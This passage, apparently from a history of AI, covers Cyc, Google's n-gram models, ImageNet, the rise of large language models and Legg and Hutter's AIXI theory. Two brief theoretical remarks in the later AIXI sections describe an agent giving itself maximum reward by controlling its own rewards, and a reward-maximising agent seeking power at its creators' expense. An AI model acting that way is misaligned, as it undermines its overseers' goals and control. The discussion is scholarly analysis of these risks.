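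Although this looks like another case of the AI effect, Hofstadter made his objection in advance, and anyone can check the objections about explanations and coverage. These objections are strongest against systems trained on thousands of similar problems, since such training may teach a skill that works only on pronouns. They are weaker against GPT-3, which had no special training and still scored within a few points of the people. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that one of the main critical studies they rely on did not examine such models. However, some of the sentences may have been in GPT-3's training data from the web, so its score doesn't settle the matter either.

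### Cyc and common-sense tests by 2026

Lenat and Marcus cited two contradictory answers from ChatGPT as evidence that language models lacked understanding. It first answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies in it. Later models answer questions like this correctly and also handle Lenat's pen and box examples. The Winograd sentences have been on the web for about 15 years, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a high score on them now.

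Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing them with longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a document or carrying out a new job from spoken or written instructions. These are harder to mark, but closer to what Nilsson wanted to measure. Lenat was probably right that a machine needs an immense amount of unstated knowledge to do such work, but he was wrong to think that people would have to write it out. Text doesn't state that a suitcase must be bigger than the trophy inside it, but it contains millions of descriptions of packing, and a model can learn from these to behave as if it had been told.

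Cycorp, meanwhile, turned to commercial work. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described the company Lucid, which was selling access to Cyc's knowledge and had worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for medical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to explain why it selected each patient. The developers had to add medical knowledge for this, much as IBM's engineers did with Watson.

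Lenat died in August 2023, a month after finishing the article with Marcus. In it they proposed combining the two approaches: Cyc could check a language model's statements and supply reasons for them, while the model could translate English into CycL, the step that had always held Cyc back. When the team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, the result looked impressive at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. They thought that even a garbled translation might be a useful start.

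*Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu's estimate, published that year, that the project cost $200 million for some 30 million assertions, and his verdict that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. In *Cyc*, Liu also blames Cycorp's secrecy and reports finding no evidence that the system had general intelligence. The secrecy makes it harder to rule out that Cyc could do more than outsiders saw, but a company with a working general intelligence would have had good reason to show it.

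The goal of a comprehensive store of knowledge has outlived the Cyc project. In July 2025, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that this goal persists in AI. Their co-authors include Michael Witbrock, who worked on Cyc; Leora Morgenstern, who helped create the Winograd challenge; and David Ferrucci, who led the team behind Watson.

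## Learning language from web-scale text: Google's word counts

While Cycorp's staff wrote down common sense one assertion at a time, researchers at Google were getting good results from programs that did little more than count words. In March 2009, Google's Halevy, Norvig and Pereira published *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which urged their colleagues to stop looking for elegant theories of language and use as much text as they could get. The title adapts that of a 1960 article in which the physicist Eugene Wigner asked why simple formulas explain so much of nature. Language does not seem to have such formulas. Even an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages.

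### The argument for more data

The three researchers held that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" that learn from less. They pointed out that machine learning's biggest successes with language had been in translation and speech recognition. Both tasks are hard, but people do them every day and leave a record. The European Union translates its documents and broadcasters caption their programmes, so a program can learn from a huge number of inputs paired with correct outputs. Hardly anyone marks the grammatical structure of sentences in daily life. Researchers who wanted a program to learn that task had to pay specialists to prepare the examples, and the specialists often disagreed.

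Memorising works surprisingly well when there are enough examples. Early translation programs relied on elaborate rules linking the grammar of one language to that of another. By 2009 statistical translation programs consisted mostly of huge tables that matched phrases in the two languages, and their builders added general rules only where these improved on the tables, as they did for dates and numbers. More examples also helped a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed unwanted objects or people from a picture and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. It did badly with thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite well with millions.

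No collection of text can cover every sentence, because people can form infinitely many. Halevy and colleagues, who made no claim about strong AI, argued that people care to make only a finite number of distinctions, and that for many tasks a billion or so examples come close to covering them. This is plausible for translating a phrase, but much less so for a conversation with a judge like Floridi, who picks questions that a program's builders will not have prepared for.

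They also argued that encoding knowledge by hand cost too much. Project Halo, an attempt to encode a chemistry textbook in logic, had worked well but cost $10,000 a page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would cost $10 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. Lenat's target was far smaller, but it was still more than his staff could write.

Halevy and colleagues thought researchers could use both logic and statistics. One system they admired had used 100 million web pages to work out which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis. It found "kale is high in calcium" in one place and "calcium helps prevent osteoporosis" in another, and combined them. Cyc could have drawn the same conclusion, but only after somebody had typed in both facts.

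### How counts predict a word

Google had already released the raw material for such work. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) announced that the company had processed 1,024,908,267,229 words of text from public web pages. It would publish counts of all 1,176,470,663 five-word sequences that appeared at least 40 times, along with counts of shorter sequences, on six DVDs. The Brown Corpus, a standard collection that linguists had carefully checked, had one million words. Google's text came from unfiltered web pages, and Norvig's *Natural Language Corpus Data* reports that it contained the misspelling "fnuny" 12,750 times, as often as the word "rebating".

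A sequence of n words is an n-gram, and a program that uses counts of such sequences to predict the next word is an n-gram language model. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the basic formula. If h stands for the last n − 1 words, w for a possible next word and C for the number of times something occurs in the text, then

P(w | h) = C(h w) ÷ C(h).

The probability of w after h is the fraction of h's occurrences in which w comes next. Suppose "cup of" occurs 10,000 times in a collection of text, and the next words have these invented counts.

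| Next word | Count after "cup of" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 4,000 | 0.40 |
| tea | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| sugar | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| tee | 2 | 0.0002 |
| rooibos | 0 | 0 |
| all other words | 1,998 | 0.1998 |

To score a longer string, the program multiplies the probabilities of its words. If "a cup" occurs 20,000 times and "a cup of" 9,000 times, the probability that "of" follows "a cup" is 0.45. If the probability that "tea" comes next is 0.30, the probability that "a cup" continues with "of tea" is 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135.

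Researchers measure the accuracy of such a model's predictions by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it would be choosing among at each step. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on another 1.5 million. A model that used no preceding words had a perplexity of 962. Using one preceding word lowered it to 170, and using two lowered it to 109.

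### Translation, speech and spelling

Many language programs finish by choosing among several possible strings of words, so the same table of counts could serve all of them. A translation program would propose many English versions of a foreign sentence, and the language model helped it choose those that read like English. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models trained on as many as 2 trillion words, with tables of up to 300 billion word sequences. These models were tables of counts, and "large language model" came to mean a neural network more than a decade later. Schwenk (2008) considered Google's entries in the official American translation evaluations a powerful demonstration of the effect of doubling a language model's size.

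Speech recognition has the same need, because "cup of tea" and "cup of tee" sound identical. With the counts above, the program would treat "tea" as 1,500 times more probable.

According to O'Reilly's *Spelling Correction*, a spelling corrector should choose the word c that maximizes P(w | c) × P(c), where w is what the person typed. P(c) is the probability of the word c, which comes from the counts, and P(w | c) is the probability that somebody who meant c would type w. Somebody who types "thew" may have meant "threw", "the", or even "thew", an obscure word for muscle. "The" has an enormous advantage because it makes up 2.2% of the trillion words, but the program must also consider how likely somebody is to type "thew" by mistake when they mean "the". Whitelaw, Hutchinson and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Web for Language Independent Spellchecking and Autocorrection*, estimated both probabilities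 from web text, misspellings included, without any hand-labeled examples.

The best figures on how much larger models help come from Google's speech recognisers. Chelba, Bikel and colleagues (2012), in *Large Scale Language Modeling in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained models on 230 billion words of search queries and tested them on other queries that people read aloud to a phone. With a table of 15 million sequences of up to three words, the recogniser got 18.7% of words wrong. With 1.6 billion sequences of up to five words, it got 16.9% wrong, a useful gain that required no new ideas. Increasing the table another eightfold, to 12.7 billion sequences, reduced the errors only to 16.8%.

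### What counting could not do

Any collection of text, however large, lacks some good phrases. Jurafsky and Martin imagine one that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". The formula gives the missing phrase a probability of zero, and because the program multiplies probabilities, any sentence containing it also gets zero. Brants and colleagues used a remedy they named "stupid backoff". If a sequence is missing, the program drops its earliest word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a penalty. A value of 0.4 worked well.

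In the invented table, "rooibos", a South African herbal tea, never follows "cup of". Suppose that "of" occurs 1,000,000 times and "of rooibos" 50 times. The score for "rooibos" is then

0.4 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00002.

The program now gives "a cup of rooibos" a probability above zero, but it still rates the typing error "a cup of tee" ten times as likely. It treats every word as a separate symbol, so nothing in the counts connects rooibos with tea.

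The other weakness is limited context. Google's published sequences stopped at five words, so a model built on them predicts each word from the previous four. If a text reads "My brother moved to Leeds in March, and since then he has lived in", the model uses only "he has lived in" and makes the same prediction whether the brother moved to Leeds or Lagos.

Longer sequences would bring back the problem of missing phrases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words there are 10^25 possible five-word sequences, but a trillion-word text can contain at most about 10^12 of them. Each further word multiplies the possibilities by 100,000. Models trained on long sequences from small collections start to reproduce the text. Jurafsky and Martin trained one on the four-word sequences in Shakespeare's works, and it produced "It cannot be but so", which is a line from *King John*. Only six different words or punctuation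 marks follow "It cannot be" in Shakespeare, so the model had few ways to continue the phrase.

Halevy and colleagues wrote that the trillion-word corpus could support a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

### Graphics processors and labelled pictures

Two other 2009 papers, neither about language, helped supply the method. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) cited some of the same evidence from Google that simple language models could beat complex ones, but they drew a different lesson. They thought the simple models won only because researchers could train them on far more data. If so, researchers should make the complex models faster to train.

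Their complex models were deep belief networks, which are neural networks that learn several layers, one at a time, from unlabelled examples. Published networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths). Training one with tens of millions of parameters could take weeks on an ordinary processor.

Raina and colleagues used a graphics card, the Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, which had 240 small processing cores. The main difficulty was moving data on and off the card. Multiplying two matrices with a million entries each took about 20 milliseconds, and the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches. For a network with 45 million parameters, the card processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while a dual-core processor needed about 35 hours,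 or 72 times as long. The speedup was smaller for smaller networks, around 13 times in one case. A four-layer network with roughly 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

The other paper, *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), introduced a collection of 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, including 147 kinds of dog. The researchers hoped to reach about 50 million images. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and collected candidate pictures from image search engines, whose results were right only about 10% of the time. Then they paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, to check each picture. Several people voted on the same picture, and harder categories needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83%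 likely that it showed a Burmese cat. In a sample of 80 categories at each level of detail, 99.7% of the labels were correct.

ImageNet qualifies the Google essay's advice to use the data that exist and not hope for labelled data that don't. Deng and colleagues showed that people could label data on a large scale if the work was simple and cheap enough. They also found that a basic recognition method did better with pictures that people had checked than with raw search results, so the quality of the data mattered as well as the quantity.

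In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a neural network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, using two graphics cards, and entered it in the annual ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, against 26.2% for the next best team. Most researchers in computer vision soon switched to neural networks.

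### From word counts to large language models

Neural networks were already making progress on language. In the early 2000s Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal had built a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers during training. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about "cup of tea" carries over to "cup of rooibos", even if that phrase never appeared in its training text. Halevy and colleagues advised against abstract representations, which they thought were hard to learn or check, and told readers to trust that human language already had words for the important concepts. They were right to recommend learning from unlabelled text, but wrong to advise against abstract representations.

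The change was gradual. As late as 2016, Damavandi, Kumar and colleagues at Google combined the two methods in *NN-grams*, a neural network that took both the preceding words and their counts as input. After training on 26 billion words, it did better than a plain n-gram model at Italian dictation.

Neural networks also let models use more of the preceding text. Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary, in which early words tended to fade. In 2017 another Google team published the transformer, which relies on attention, the innovation McClelland singled out. A transformer can directly use any earlier word within its window. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and later models have windows of a million or more.

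The last requirement was scale. OpenAI's researchers found that prediction errors fell smoothly as they increased the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power, so they could estimate a larger model's performance before training it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a third of the length of the text that Google had counted in 2006. Google therefore had enough text for a GPT-3 in 2006, but it lacked the network design and computing power to learn that much from it.

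### Why one program learned many tasks

Nobody trained GPT-2 to translate, summarise or answer questions, but it could do a little of each. GPT-3 could do much more, often when its input included a few examples.

OpenAI's researchers offered an explanation in 2019 that extends Halevy and colleagues' point about records of everyday work. Web text is full of tasks that people have already done, so a program that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at the tasks. If a page gives a sentence in French and then continues "which in English means", a program can predict the next words well only by translating. Exam papers come with answers, and articles come with summaries. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later gave the example of a detective story that ends by naming the culprit. Predicting that name well requires working out who did it.

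This explains why the abilities appear together, but not why the network learns to do a task instead of memorising examples of it. One answer is that a general method often takes less space to store than the examples. A table of the sums of all pairs of six-digit numbers would need about 800 billion entries, while the procedure for adding them fits on a page and also works for pairs that never appeared in training. Researchers have watched small networks trained on simple arithmetic memorise the problems first and only much later start answering new ones correctly, and in some cases have worked out the method the network acquired. The evidence for the largest models is patchier, and they certainly memorise a lot too.

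Next-word prediction doesn't fully explain what the models can do, either. GPT-3 might respond to a question by writing more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Companies therefore train their models further on sample answers written by people, on people's ratings of the model's own answers, and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. How much each kind of training contributes is still uncertain.

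### What the critics think is missing

Some critics think the method is wrong in principle. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected words to things. Unlike Searle in his Chinese room argument, Bender and Koller predicted that the system's answers would fail. That makes their argument easier to test, and current models give sensible advice in far stranger situations.

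Yann LeCun, who pioneered neural networks for images, has a more practical objection. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world, and that machines will need to learn how the world behaves from video and acting in it. This objection applies directly to Nilsson's roofer's helper, but less to his paralegal.

François Chollet objected that language models store a vast number of patterns and small procedures from their training text and apply whichever one fits, so a high score mostly reflects how familiar the test is. As evidence, he cited his own puzzles, in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on these puzzles hardly improved.

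Then, in December 2024, an OpenAI model called o3, which reasons at length before it answers, solved most of them. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but credited the model's reasoning rather than its size. He had a point, since enlarging the earlier models had not been enough. But o3 was still a language model with further training. The best models of late 2026 also do well on the harder puzzles he has since helped to design. His remaining complaint is about efficiency, the standard he proposed in 2019.

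## A formal theory of general intelligence: AIXI and its 2009 approximation

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence with a single equation twelve years before Chollet proposed his standard. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they looked for what experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common and settled on an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

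### Intelligence as an equation

In this theory an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter used rewards, much as animal trainers use food, because explaining the goal in words would work only with agents that understood language.

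One example is a game in which somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and guess differently. Almost any game, puzzle or test can be described in the same way.

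The definition combines an agent's results in infinitely many environments, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

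They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because they contain no pattern that a short program could use. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

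| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| π (pi) | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ (mu) | One environment |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, in bits |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |

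Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Limiting the total reward in each environment to 1 avoids a choice between quick and patient agents. Without the limit, which agent scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. With the limit, each environment's reward schedule determines how much speed matters there.

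Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the most complex one and none in the other two, while a generalist gets half the full reward in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity 2 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complexity 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complexity 10 | 1/1024 ≈ 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
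| **Universal intelligence** | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.14** |

The generalist's score is more than 140 times higher. Legg and Hutter's real example of a specialist is Deep Blue. It is superb at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, so its universal intelligence is very low. They argued that a program that only kept a table of which action had brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it could exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. A program that also used earlier observations would generally do better still, and so would one that planned ahead. They illustrated planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will never climb.

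The equation ranks simple agents like these in the order most people would expect, but Legg and Hutter admitted that it is usually hard to prove how more complicated agents rank.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

In 2000, Hutter described the best possible agent, which he called AIXI, and the measure grew out of that work. AIXI combines a way of predicting what will happen with a way of choosing what to do.

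To predict, AIXI uses every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, given the actions it took. Each program is one hypothesis about the environment, and a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. If AIXI looked only one step ahead, it would choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a), summed over every program q that fits the past,

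where r(q, a) is the reward that program q predicts for the action.

Suppose only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter gets eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the longer predicts the opposite. Both predict 0.5 for staying. The expected rewards are 0.89 for left, 0.11 for right and 0.5 for staying, so AIXI goes left. If it then gets no reward, the shorter program no longer fits and AIXI relies entirely on the longer one.

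AIXI looks further ahead in the same way, except that it considers every possible response to each action, then its own best reply to each response, and so on. It therefore needs no separate rule for exploration. Trying something unfamiliar means less reward now, but if the information is likely to more than make up for this later, the action already has the higher expected total reward.

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by construction, but that measure is an average over environments, so an agent can choose well and still lose in a particular one. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is answering yes each time, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A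 player who failed to notice the pattern might survive, but would not be more intelligent for having done so.

No computer can run AIXI. To find all the programs that fit the past, it would have to run every program, and some run forever without producing the next output. Turing proved that no general method can tell in advance which programs will eventually stop. A computer can only approximate the answer, getting closer as it runs more programs for longer. Even with a finite list of hypotheses, checking every possible future would take far too long. "A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation" (2009) therefore treated AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour that could guide the design of practical programs.

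### Scaling AIXI down

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and Silver, September 2009) described a program based on AIXI that could run on a workstation. The program replaced both halves of AIXI with approximations that a computer could calculate.

For prediction, they gave up arbitrary programs and used only prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. The agent's record of actions, observations and rewards is one long string of 0s and 1s. A small tree might distinguish three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two bits were 1 then 0, or the last two were both 0. Each case has its own probability that the next bit will be 1, which the program estimates by counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a case so far, the estimate is

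(b + ½) ÷ (a + b + 1).

The estimate is 0.5 with no evidence and 0.875 after three ones and no zeros. The method closely resembles Google's word counts, but it counts bits instead of words. Adding a half to each count keeps unseen events from getting a probability of zero, as "stupid backoff" does.

Nobody knows beforehand how many bits back the program should look, so it takes a weighted average of the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth. A tree whose description is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(-n). A tree with a single case takes one bit to describe and gets 1/2, while the three-case tree takes five bits and gets 1/32 (if the maximum depth is at least three). This applies AIXI's preference for simplicity to a much smaller set of hypotheses. Trees that predict well gain weight as evidence comes in. The number of trees is still enormous, growing roughly as 2^(2^D) for a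 maximum depth of D, but an algorithm from information theory, context tree weighting, computes the same average in a number of steps proportional to D. In the experiments D was between 32 and 96.

Planning by brute force was also impossible. The program's encoding of a tic-tac-toe board allowed 19,683 different observations, and there were nine possible moves. Looking nine moves ahead would have meant considering (9 × 19,683)^9 sequences, or about 10^47, because the program had no advance information about which boards were possible.

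The program therefore sampled futures, a method that was already successful in computer Go. It imagined an action, drew a response at random according to the probabilities in its model, imagined another action, and continued for a fixed number of steps. Then it added up the rewards. In situations it had already explored, it tried the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + C × √(log T ÷ t),

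where T counts the simulations that have reached this situation, t counts those that tried this action, and the average is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term is large for neglected actions, so the program keeps checking them, but it spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The constant C sets the balance. Beyond the explored part it picked actions at random. After hundreds or thousands of simulations, it took the real action with the best average. A program like this can stop at any time with a usable answer, and it tends to improve when it has longer to think.

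### The games it learned

Veness and colleagues tried the agent on eight small problems without telling it the rules. It got the highest possible reward in seven. In the simplest, it moved left and right along a corridor of four identical-looking squares and found a reward on the third. In others, it was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, or played rock-paper-scissors against one that always repeated rock after winning with it.

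The most interesting problem is called Tiger. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 and opening the wrong one costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5,

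so it is a mistake. If the agent listens twice and gets the same answer, the chance that it is right rises to about 97%, and opening the door is worth about +6.7. At first the agent avoided both doors, because it was too uncertain about the consequences. With more experience it learned to listen several times before opening one, and to keep listening if the reports conflicted. Nobody had programmed it to gather information.

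In a harder version, the agent started in a chair, could hear the tiger only while sitting, and had to stand up before opening a door. It needed about 10,000 simulations per move. After about 5,000 cycles of experience, its results got worse for a time because it had stopped avoiding the doors before its model was good enough to choose between them.

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reported how much experience and computation the agent needed to play about as well as possible. It added Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, in which the agent learned a nearly ideal reply to an opponent using the game-theoretically optimal strategy.

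| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Cheese maze | 50,000 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Tiger | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10.8 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 5,000 | 8.4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

These figures compared well with those of rival programs. Active-LZ, another general learning program, still had not reached the best possible play at rock-paper-scissors after 100 million cycles. But the figures were far worse than a person's. The agent makes at most five moves in a legal game of tic-tac-toe, so 500,000 cycles is about 100,000 games, while a child needs only a handful.

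The agent spent much of that time learning not to play in an occupied square. When Veness and colleagues also told it whether its last move had been legal, it quickly learned to follow the rules. But a person had to recognise that this information would be useful. Deciding what is relevant was also McClelland's problem at the bridge table, and here too the programmer solved it. People also chose how to encode each game in bits, how far back the agent looked, and how far ahead it planned (between 2 and 12 steps).

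The eighth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent received only 16 bits per step instead of a view of the maze. The bits recorded nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, food it could see or smell, and whether a power pill was working. The game has more than 2^50 possible states. After 2.5 million cycles the agent avoided walls, found food and ran away from ghosts. It had not learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors.

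The method was general in that the same learning and planning algorithms handled every game, which neither Deep Blue nor Watson could have done. But it could handle only tiny worlds. Its model kept separate statistics for each recent string of bits, so what it learned in one situation did not carry over to similar ones, and a rich world contains too many situations to visit each often enough to learn about it. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, though they were optimistic that better models and more computing power would help.

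### Objections to the measure

One serious objection is that complexity, the length of the shortest program, depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter replied that any such machine can simulate any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of the simulator to each complexity, and that this length is small for reasonable machines.

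However, the complexity is an exponent, so a simulator of only 20 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the toy example, if another machine gave the three environments complexities of 10, 5 and 2 instead of 2, 5 and 10, the specialist would score 0.25 and the generalist would still score 0.14, which would reverse their order.

Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, later showed how badly AIXI can behave when the machine is poorly chosen. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), they constructed a machine that gives a high probability to a world that is normal as long as the agent follows some fixed rule of behaviour, but where breaking the rule even once means zero reward forever. Obeying the rule never produces any evidence against this belief, so AIXI keeps obeying, unless the rule promises so little reward that it has almost nothing to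 lose. They also proved that for agents with a finite lifetime, every rule of behaviour is AIXI's for some choice of machine, so some machine would give even Deep Blue the highest possible intelligence score.

A defender can sensibly reply that nobody would choose such a machine, but then somebody must judge which machines are reasonable, and the equation was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary. Deliberate exploration can alleviate the problem for the agent, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, but it would not repair the measure.

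The preference for simplicity can be questioned for other reasons. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting the environments. Some unequal weighting is necessary, since the No Free Lunch theorem implies that no method beats any other on average if all problems count the same, but the theorem doesn't require the weights to favour simplicity.

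The main gap in Legg and Hutter's measure as a test for strong AI is that it does not identify a human-level score. They did not know what a person would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. They wanted an absolute scale, since IQ only compares people with one another. Their measure is reasonable for comparing machines, but it does not show whether a machine has reached strong AI. Nilsson's employment test addresses that directly, but it depends on the jobs people happen to do.

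Other critics doubt that earning reward is the same as being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block had described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answered that they did not care how a machine worked if it could solve a huge range of problems. They replied similarly to Searle's Chinese room, arguing that if understanding affects what a system can do, their measure already counts it, and if not, it has no practical importance. Both replies are adequate if the aim is a machine that can do people's work, but they will not satisfy anyone who, like Chollet, judges intelligence by how a system acquired its skill.

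Reward is also a problem within the theory. The measure assumes that rewards come from the environment, whereas people's rewards, such as relief from pain, come largely from within. Legg and Hutter admitted that an agent in control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a separate goal system, outside both agent and environment, would be more accurate, but left it out for simplicity.

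### The theory in 2025 and 2026

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the AIXI framework but generalises it from rewards to other measures of how good an outcome is. One motive is safety, since an agent that maximises reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) departs further from the framework by measuring the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. It also distinguishes a look-up table from an algorithm that gives the same answers, a difference that Legg and Hutter thought unimportant.

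AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. So its hypotheses cannot include itself or another AIXI it might interact with. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like them.

Legg and Hutter returned to the subject in June 2026 in *From AGI to ASI*, a long Google DeepMind report they co-wrote (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The report keeps universal intelligence as a theoretical scale, with AIXI at its upper end, but its threshold for AGI is the performance of the median person on most cognitive tasks. This in effect accepts the objection about human ability.

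They also acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough by itself to build a modern engine. The theory may still help to explain why language models work. Predicting a text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and in 2006 Hutter set up a prize for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. Legg and Hutter discussed the criticism that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI. The success of large language models, whose basic training is prediction, has since considerably weakened that criticism. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such training can be seen as a limited version of the predicting half of AIXI, and that developers would have to add the planning half. They call the arguments for taking this approach all the way to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive.

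Nobody has found a satisfactory way to measure an actual machine on the scale. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a practical test and acknowledged that building one was not straightforward. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy efficiency, adopts the definition and then, because nobody can compute it in practice, replaces the infinite sum with

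I(π) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ,

where each P is the agent's score on one task, between 0 and 1, and each w is the weight of that task. Anybody can calculate this, but somebody has to choose the tasks and the weights, as a group of AGI researchers had set out to do in October 2009.

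## The October 2009 roadmap: seven tests for general intelligence

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to work out how to measure their field's progress. Their article, by Adams, Goertzel, Bach and nine others, appeared in AI Magazine in 2012. The group did not think Legg and Hutter's equation was enough. People can do many things, but mostly in the kind of world they grow up in, and nobody knew how to describe that kind of world formally, so the group looked for tasks instead.

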